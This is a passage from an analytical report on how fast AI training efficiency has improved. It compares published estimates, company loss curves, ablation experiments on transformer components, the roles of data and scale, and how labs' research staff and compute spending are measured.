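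The method also provides little information about individual years. Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after the change whichever year they chose, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

### Estimating the rate from benchmark scores

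A model's performance on Wikipedia text is weak evidence of whether it can write software or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks test such abilities more directly, but the best models soon reach the top score on each one, which makes long trends hard to follow. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine 38 benchmarks into a single scale to address this.

They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and then choose the values that best reproduce 1,324 published scores from 179 models:

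score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The slope measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. We can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark through other models that were tested on both of their benchmarks.

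The next step relates capability, C, to training compute, T:

C = k × ln T + q

The constant k determines how much capability rises for a given proportional increase in compute, and q (b in the paper) is the quality of the training recipe. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k).

To estimate k, the paper uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes that share one recipe. Within a generation, q stays constant, so differences in capability should come only from compute. This improves on the 2024 study, where methods and scale changed together. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, so A grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

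That figure depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies k:

| Llama generation | k | Yearly gain in A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If more compute improves capability only slightly, better recipes must explain more of the past improvement, which raises Δq. Matching each unit of that improvement would also take more compute. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspect but gives no good reason to exclude it, so four models account for much of the upper end of the range.

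The choice of models also affects the central estimate, which rises to 9× a year if one follows the models with the best recipes (the highest q) instead of the most capable ones. These can be different models because a company can lead in capability by spending more on compute even when a rival's recipe is better. The paper leaves out distilled models, since their training compute does not include the teacher model's. It also assumes that k is the same at every scale.

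### Why published rates run from 1.1× to 300×

Epoch AI lists several of these estimates side by side, including one from 2025 by Aaron Scher, who measured how much less compute later models needed to catch up with earlier ones. The two older studies of image recognition are here for comparison:

| Estimate | Performance measure | Gain in A per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | not given |
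| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank | about 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Capability, mostly from pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Scher, 2025 | Capability, mostly from pretraining | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
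| Ho's best guess, 2026 | Capability, with post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The figures 1.1× and 300× are the outermost ends of the error bars in Ho's chart of pretraining estimates. The central estimates for language models lie between about 3× and 20×. Even this narrower range compounds to very different gains over five years, from 243× at 3× a year to 100,000× at 10× and 3.2 million× at 20×.

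Short time spans explain some of the extreme values. Suppose an analyst's estimate of the ratio between two models' compute is off by a factor of two. The resulting yearly rate is off by a factor of only 1.2 if the models came out four years apart, but by a factor of 16 if they came out three months apart. Forecasters care most about recent progress, but estimates based only on recent models are the noisiest because they cover short spans.

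The studies also measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. The benchmark studies include later models and some of the gains from post-training, so their estimates need not match the 2024 study's, even with perfect data. Ho's 10× is a personal judgement about all training compute, with an 80% chance of being between 2× and 50×, and Ho concedes that it could change from day to day. For a forecast of pretraining loss, about 3× is the better starting point. A forecast of benchmark performance should start higher and include the wide range.

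Ho also tests the 10× figure against two models, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. They came out almost six years apart, so at that rate A should have grown about a million-fold between them, even though their designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that better data and scale-dependent innovations account for much of this growth, but isn't sure that they add up to a million-fold gain.

### Four sources of bias

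Companies often do not disclose training compute, so analysts estimate it. Overestimating a recent model's compute makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. Suppose A grew 10× a year for two years, and the newer model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but outsiders believe it took 2 × 10^26. They will calculate total growth of 25× instead of 100×, and report 5× a year. The error cancels only if they overestimated the older models by the same factor. Outsiders may have made this error with Anthropic's models. In 2026, McCandlish disclosed how little compute most of them had needed and added that people had tended to overestimate it, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

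Benchmark-targeted training raises the estimate. If a developer adds data that resembles the test questions, the model reaches a given score with less compute but doesn't improve as much at other tasks. Ho thinks this calls for slightly more scepticism about fast rates but no drastic correction, because newer models also perform better on tasks nobody trained them for. Any specific size for the correction would be a guess.

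Missing post-training compute has the same effect when post-training is growing. If a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the analyst counts only the pretraining, T is half its true value and the missing factor of two ends up in A. Analysts can't easily fix this because too little public data exists on post-training compute. Epoch AI lists estimates for single advances, usually 5× to 30× for individual post-training techniques and roughly 10× for early reasoning models on science and math benchmarks. The only yearly figure on the list, 3×, comes from an Anthropic policy document, which gives it as an informal estimate without explanation.

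Parker Whitfill objects that the 2024 study's formula makes software quality depend only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Suppose developer X needs four times as much compute as developer Y for the same capability, and neither improves. If a dataset contains X's models from 2023 and Y's models from 2025, the compute needed for that capability will seem to halve every year. If the dates were reversed, methods would seem to get worse.

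Whitfill argued that the bias could go in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers had estimated. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Growth nine times slower would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years, a gain of about 1.1× a year. That is the pessimistic extreme, but the "Secret Sauce" study found differences of up to 61 times between developers, so it is hard to assume that the bias is small. Comparing models from a single developer avoids the problem, if that developer publishes enough about them.

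### What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. The series comes from one developer and uses a private test set, so it avoids Whitfill's objection and the worst of the problem with public benchmarks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

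This does not mean that A has grown seven times as fast. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of these models. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, attributes the acceleration mostly to a combination of long-term research and investment in compute. Even the growth in effective compute, A × T, is uncertain, because nobody knows the minimum possible loss on this text.

That unknown minimum can have a large effect on the estimate. The loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose the removable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to effective compute to the power −0.15, which follows from α = β = 0.3 if a developer expands parameters and data equally. If the minimum is 0.3, the removable loss fell from 0.61 to 0.46, which takes about 6.6 times as much effective compute. If the minimum is 0.6, it fell from 0.31 to 0.16, which takes about 82 times as much. Both minimums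 are invented, but the published series fits either. An outsider would need the minimum, the exponent and the training compute to calculate a yearly rate for A from this curve.

Changes in how developers split text into tokens can also distort the series. Suppose an old tokeniser divides a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.9 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokeniser divides the same file into 900 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will still have a total loss of 900, but its average loss will be 1.0, so it will look worse. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

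Other developers can avoid the tokeniser problem by using the same tokeniser. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokeniser and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that developers with different tokenisers measure bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the file's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens.

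Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December with a similar curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, according to 机器之心, and then from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The decline was about 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.043 in the second. Part of the difference may arise because released models are plotted at their release dates, while an internal model has no release delay. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

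Kaplan's main evidence about the limits of loss comes from setting it beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability scale that uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
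| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which gained their extra ability from large-scale reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. OpenAI concedes the point about reasoning. Mowshowitz goes further, taking the nearly flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as a sign that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training.

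Estimating A from loss alone would therefore have shown almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, even though the capability index showed a great deal. According to 机器之心, METR found the opposite mismatch in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall 4 to 10 times as fast but the capability index did not accelerate as much. Inferring capability from loss using their earlier relationship would have overestimated the gain.

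Developers can also change the loss without changing how useful the model is. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate is reduced at the end of training and adding other training objectives. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues raise these cases because Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits based on loss, which would give companies a reason to make their figures look worse. An analyst who only wants to measure progress has less reason to worry about deliberate manipulation. But a company that switches to predicting several tokens at once for ordinary engineering reasons could still cause a break in its curve that an outsider might mistake for a change in the rate of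 progress.

Even a complete set of published losses and compute figures would not show what a developer could have achieved by scaling up the old method. Ho gives the example of GPT-4 trained with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. No developer has published such a run, so researchers using the observational methods have to infer its result from models that differ in many other ways. They can find out directly by training with the old and new methods at several scales, though few could afford to do this at the size of GPT-4.

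## How to find which changes produced the gains

Published results can show how fast the compute requirement fell, but not which changes to the training recipe were responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to identify those changes. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the years up to 2023.

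### Removing one component at a time

An ablation assigns credit to a single change like this:

1. Train a model with the complete modern recipe and record how much compute it needs to reach a chosen loss.
2. Replace one component with its predecessor, tune the learning rate again, and train to the same loss.
3. Divide the second amount of compute by the first. The ratio is the gain in A from that component.

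Gundlach and colleagues used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. With 20 tokens of web text per parameter, a run took only about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They measured these gains:

| Change | What it affects | Gain in A |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Where the network rescales its signals | 1.87× |
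| AdamW instead of SGD | The optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that units apply to their inputs | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | The formula for rescaling signals | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05× |

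Multiplying these gains together gives the correct total only if the changes don't affect each other. To test this, the team reversed four post-2017 changes at once, to the normalisation, encoding, unit function and schedule, which produced a "Retro" transformer close to the original design. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33×. (Comparing individual training runs, instead of curves fitted to many runs, gives 2.7×, which is still below the prediction.) From an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7×, but the team measured 7.9×.

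Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Suppose two changes to a training recipe together halve the compute requirement, but neither works without the other. Removing either doubles the requirement, so ablations show a 2× gain from each. Multiplying these gains gives 4×, twice the real gain.

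Ablations can also understate how much a change contributes. If two changes fix the same instability, removing either one alone makes little difference, so both appear to contribute almost nothing. Researchers can only catch these errors by removing the changes together as well as one by one.

Some improvements are hard to test on such small models, so the team took estimates from other papers. These were at most 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 1.68× for better tokenisers and at most 3× for data selection. The team put the total from improvements like these and the total from its own ablations at under 10× each. At small scales it could therefore explain less than 100× of the 22,000×, leaving a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

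### How the transformer's advantage grows with scale

Scale-dependent innovations could supply the missing factor, since a test on a tiny model understates a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries along a summary of what came before, while a transformer can compare the tokens in a passage directly. For each design, they fitted a curve to the best results:

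L − 1.9 = a × T^(−c)

Here 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and a is a constant. The exponent c determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times less. The transformer's fitted curve reaches these losses at roughly 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so the gain rose from 7.9× to 29× while compute rose 30-fold. If the gain grows as a power of compute, the exponent g and the gain at 10^23 FLOP are

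g = ln(29 ÷ 7.9) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.38

gain at 10^23 FLOP ≈ 7.9 × (10^8)^0.38 ≈ 9,000×

The fitted exponents give nearly the same g, since 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1 is about 0.39. The paper's first version had gains of 6.3× and 26×, the figures Epoch AI reported. Those gains imply a g of 0.42 and a gain of about 14,000× at 10^23 FLOP. A fairly small revision of the measurements cut the extrapolated gain by more than a third.

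The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10^17 FLOP. To match a transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP, an LSTM would need 9 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine billion times as much as that run. Even the 29× seems to depend partly on the fitted line, because the LSTM would need about 9 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, which is more than the largest run used. Ho objects in Epoch AI's newsletter that the relationship between gain and scale might be different at larger scales. A comparison at 10^20 or 10^21 FLOP would be a much stronger test and wouldn't require training an unreasonably large LSTM.

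At compute levels closer to those of the experiments, the curves agree fairly well with other work. They give a gain of 77× at 2017 compute levels, while Ho and colleagues attributed 60× to the transformer. Another group estimated 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP. Researchers in speech recognition also found that loss falls faster with scale for transformers than for LSTMs. Several earlier studies, however, found that changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affects the exponent, and the later changes to the transformer fit that pattern. The difference between exponents of 0.093 and 0.089 would roughly double the combined gain from those later changes between 10^16 and 10^23 FLOP, which is much less than the growth in the transformer's advantage.

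### Rebalancing model size and data

The other scale-dependent innovation is Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the 2020 scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this gain by assuming the newer law is correct and calculating how much compute a developer would waste by following the older one. They did not train models to measure it.

With a budget of 10^23 FLOP, the best split under the older law is about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. Under the newer law it is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, and a developer following the newer law could match the older law's loss with roughly a seventh of the compute. By the same formula, the saving is 3.4× at 10^22 FLOP, 1.2× at 10^20 and almost nothing at 10^19. These figures overstate the historical gain if developers did not follow the older law, and for many models nobody outside the company knows what they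 did.

Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

### Dividing up the 22,000×

To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues needed to know how much compute developers were using each year. They took the trend for notable models, which rises 4.1-fold a year, and calculated the gain over an LSTM at the 2023 level. It comes to 3,360×, made up as follows:

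| Source of the gain | Gain by 2023 | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older balance of size and data | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 2× | 9% |
| The other changes in their experiments | 1.3× | 3% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. That total is lower than the 9,000× calculated above partly because the trend had not yet reached 10^23 FLOP in 2023. The team scaled down the gains of the smaller changes to allow for their interactions, and left out tokenisers and data selection because those estimates were uncertain.

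The revised paper explains 3,360× of the 22,000× gain, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. The first version explained 6,930×, a figure still in the paper's ICML 2026 abstract, and left a factor of only 3.2. Byrnes found that suspiciously good, since the study omits methods for handling long texts and other improvements that should have contributed something. The larger unexplained factor in the revision leaves more room for them.

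Neither figure is precise, because the total depends heavily on the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. If that gap is 25% larger or smaller and the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP stays fixed, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If that loss also varies, the range widens to between 17× and 2.16 million×, though many of those curves would no longer match the experiments. The shares are more reliable than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these cases.

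Better tuning of the LSTM could narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The standard LSTM recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and the team left it off for its main experiments. Other such improvements may remain, and any that helped more at larger scales would reduce the gain the team credits to the transformer.

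### Do mixture-of-experts models gain more than 2×?

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have far more parameters without performing more operations per token. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with a constant gain of 2×, based on earlier comparisons that mostly found 2× or less.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) objects that the gain is probably larger and grows with compute. It cites one paper's estimate of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another's of 20× at only 10^20. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but both papers found that the advantage over an ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, keeps growing with compute.

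Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total from 3,360× to about 11,800× and leave less than a factor of two unexplained. Scale-dependent changes would then make up about 97% of that total. With 20×, the total would be 33,600×, more than the gain it should explain. The latest version of the paper acknowledges that better recipes for mixture-of-experts models might be scale-dependent, but says they came after the period it covers. That is a reasonable defence of the historical total, but a constant 2× looks too low for models from 2024 onwards.

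### Better data as an explanation

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mainly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

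The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, so the comparison mixes the effects of better data and more compute. Millidge also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI companies as far as Millidge can tell. That spending shows that developers value the data, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge acknowledges the lack of detailed evidence, calling the argument "theoretically just vibes", and proposes training old and new recipes on old and new datasets with the same compute to see which makes the difference.

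The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author ran such a test in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12× gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain.

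The gains from recipe and data don't multiply either. Their product is 44×, but changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Compute savings can fail to multiply even when benchmark scores are mostly additive, as they were here, with the separate effects of recipe and data explaining 88% of the variation.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, computer code and medical papers, did worse than models trained on an older set of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and the co-author think the benchmarks, which consist of ordinary English questions, didn't test what models learn from the Pile. The datasets might have ranked differently on a programming test.

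The data gain also may not hold at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so its training text has to be chosen carefully, while a large one can learn from far more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering can also leave so little text that a large model has to train on the same pages many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

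Results from somewhat larger models suggest the opposite. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites runs in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Patel's largest budget. The average score on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 across three datasets, a larger difference than the gain from the architectural change the paper proposes. All three datasets were already filtered, so the runs show that the choice of filter still matters at that scale, but they don't show what would happen without a filter.

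The data explanation and the scale explanation partly explain different measurements. Gundlach's team and the historical estimate both use loss, mostly on ordinary text, and training on exam-style questions may do little to lower it. A co-author of the MIT study makes the same distinction in a discussion of Millidge's essay, *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*. The team does not claim that data fills the remaining gap, or that its results explain broader improvements in capability. The transformer and scale therefore deserve more weight in explaining the fall in loss up to 2023, while data deserves more weight in explaining benchmark scores.

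In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives weight to both better data and scale-dependent innovations as explanations. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so those two techniques can't explain all of it.

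### How a few ideas can look like a steady flow

If training compute rises 4.1-fold a year and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as compute^0.38, that advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^0.38, or about 1.7, every year. An analyst who compares each year's best model with an LSTM will therefore record steady algorithmic progress even if there have been no new algorithmic ideas since 2017. In that case, comparing the same models with an earlier transformer would show no progress. Ho and colleagues could not correct for this in their benchmark study because they had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale.

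Efficiency gains that come from scale can distort estimates of what researchers achieve. Suppose a lab's efficiency relative to an LSTM triples in a year. If 1.7× of that comes from running the transformer at a larger scale, the year's new ideas contributed only about 1.8×. Dividing the full threefold gain by the number of researchers would credit the current staff with work that the transformer's inventors did years earlier. To avoid this, an analyst can compare this year's training recipe with last year's at the same compute, preferably close to the scale of a real training run.

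Forethought shows the size of the effect using the first version of the MIT figures. As compute grew between 2017 and 2025, A rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that came from the transformer. Byrnes makes a similar guess, though he has no experience training language models. Excluding the transformer and the later correction to its scaling, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

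Everyone else's work was also valuable, because without it developers could not have run transformers at the scale where they gain most. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and Patel and the co-author argue that many changes to the recipe were valuable mainly because they removed such obstacles. Much of the remaining effort went into data, where progress often comes from trying many filters and keeping the one that works. Ryan Greenblatt, whom they quote, expects automated researchers to be good at that kind of search.

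Scale also affects who can discover the next major improvement. A university group that compared the two scaling laws at 10^19 FLOP would have found practically no difference, however talented its members were. In larger experiments, a scale-dependent change is hard to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten a well-tuned LSTM by so much that researchers would soon have noticed. Besides allowing more experiments, more compute can therefore partly make up for a lack of research judgement.

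The same reasoning makes it harder to predict progress if training runs stopped growing. The slower growth at 10^18 FLOP suggests that new ideas alone would bring much smaller gains. But developers now work at scales that earlier researchers never reached, and Forethought points out that they may find more or better improvements there than the record from smaller models suggests.

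## How to count researchers, engineers and their experiments

To explain or project growth in algorithmic efficiency (A), an analyst also has to measure the research effort behind it. This requires a growth rate for each input (people, experimental compute and AI labour) and a rule for combining the three rates into one.

### Choosing a measure of research labour

Frontier labs seldom say how many of their employees work on training methods, so analysts have to use a substitute. The candidates all include some people who do nothing for A and leave out others who matter:

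| Measure | What it overcounts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| All staff of a lab | Sales, legal and support staff, and engineers who build products | Contractors, universities and open-source contributors |
| Research staff of a lab | Researchers who work on matters other than training methods | Engineers whose job titles don't mention research |
| Workers in AI-related occupations | Programmers who never train a model | Students, and workers outside the country that collects the statistics |
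| Authors of AI papers | People who apply existing methods to other fields | Company staff who don't publish |
| Papers | Small or repetitive results | Unpublished work |

Total staff is the easiest count to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and a separate estimate of the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024. Anthropic seems to have kept up this pace. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which is about 2.5× a year. Anthropic now has around 5,300 employees.

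These totals aren't fully comparable across companies. Epoch AI tries to count only full-time, permanent staff, so it leaves out part-time data contractors. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's total includes support staff, while Google's may leave out people who do the same jobs in other divisions. One company's growth rate is more reliable than a comparison between two companies, as long as the company doesn't reorganise during the period measured.

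Total staff can also grow faster than research staff. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, half of them researchers, and a year later it has 2,500 employees and 1,000 researchers. Its headcount has grown 2.5×, but its research staff has only doubled. Something like this may be happening at the frontier labs as they acquire more customers. Epoch AI analyzed their job postings and found an increase concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. The people in these roles may be engineers, but they don't improve training methods.

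Job postings are a poor measure of staff, because a team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing or could have just started. Announced plans are also a poor measure. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments, but an analyst can't count that as growth until the company has hired the people.

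Counts of workers by occupation and counts of papers cover the whole field, including universities. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measure labour by the number of people in computing occupations. They find that the yearly output of papers and patents has grown about 7% a year, doubling about every ten years, although patents have grown much faster since 2012. Papers are an output of research, but analysts sometimes use them as a proxy for research effort.

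The choice of measure can matter more than any error in the data. Suppose A triples every year. If the chosen measure of research effort also triples, the return to effort, r, is 1. If it grows by only 7% a year, r is about 16. To explain one lab's gains, an analyst should count that lab's research staff, and use total staff only if nothing better is available. Explaining progress across the field requires a wider measure, but a count of all programmers or all papers mostly reflects people who have little to do with training frontier models.

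### How labs divide their research compute

When a company releases a model, outsiders often estimate the compute of its final training run. The company will also have used compute to test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that it never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare these costs at three companies:

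| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures come from media reports. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that another 2026 study found similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The pattern holds for companies of very different sizes and for at least one noncommercial project.

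For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the chips' peak speed, their utilisation and the hourly price. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.25 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They also match each period of spending to models released one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development some months before its release.

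MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02. The model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final training cost, but that cost could be anywhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. That figure is too low because the research spending in the denominator still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing Hailuo.

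All these shares refer to dollars, not operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix errors. Suppose final runs account for 10% of spending and reach 40% utilisation, while everything else reaches 20%. The final runs would then perform 18% of the operations. An analyst who multiplied a model's training FLOP by ten to estimate the total FLOP of its development would get nearly twice the true figure.

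The remaining 90% or so of the spending also covers more than experiments. It includes synthetic data, for instance, which goes directly into the final model. Since 2026 it has also included a good deal of AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst who treats all research compute except final runs as experimental compute will count that work as experiments, and will count it twice if they add a separate figure for AI labour.

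Few of the available growth rates for compute separate research from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Its *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in spending on all compute at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* comes closer to isolating research. It estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, almost five times as much.

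### How much of the budget pays for people

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Newer accounts allow a rough check of that estimate. The figures in this table for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic in 2025 come from Epoch AI. The compute figure for Anthropic in 2026 is an estimate by Tom's Hardware. The staff figure for that year is the $4.8 billion Anthropic spent on personnel in the first nine months, minus $1.7 billion for the third quarter. Both amounts are from TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

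| Company and period | Research compute | All staff | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at most 41% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $3.1 billion | at most 34% |

Anthropic's 2025 figure is only an upper bound because Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from other costs. It also relies on press reports of projections made near the end of the year.

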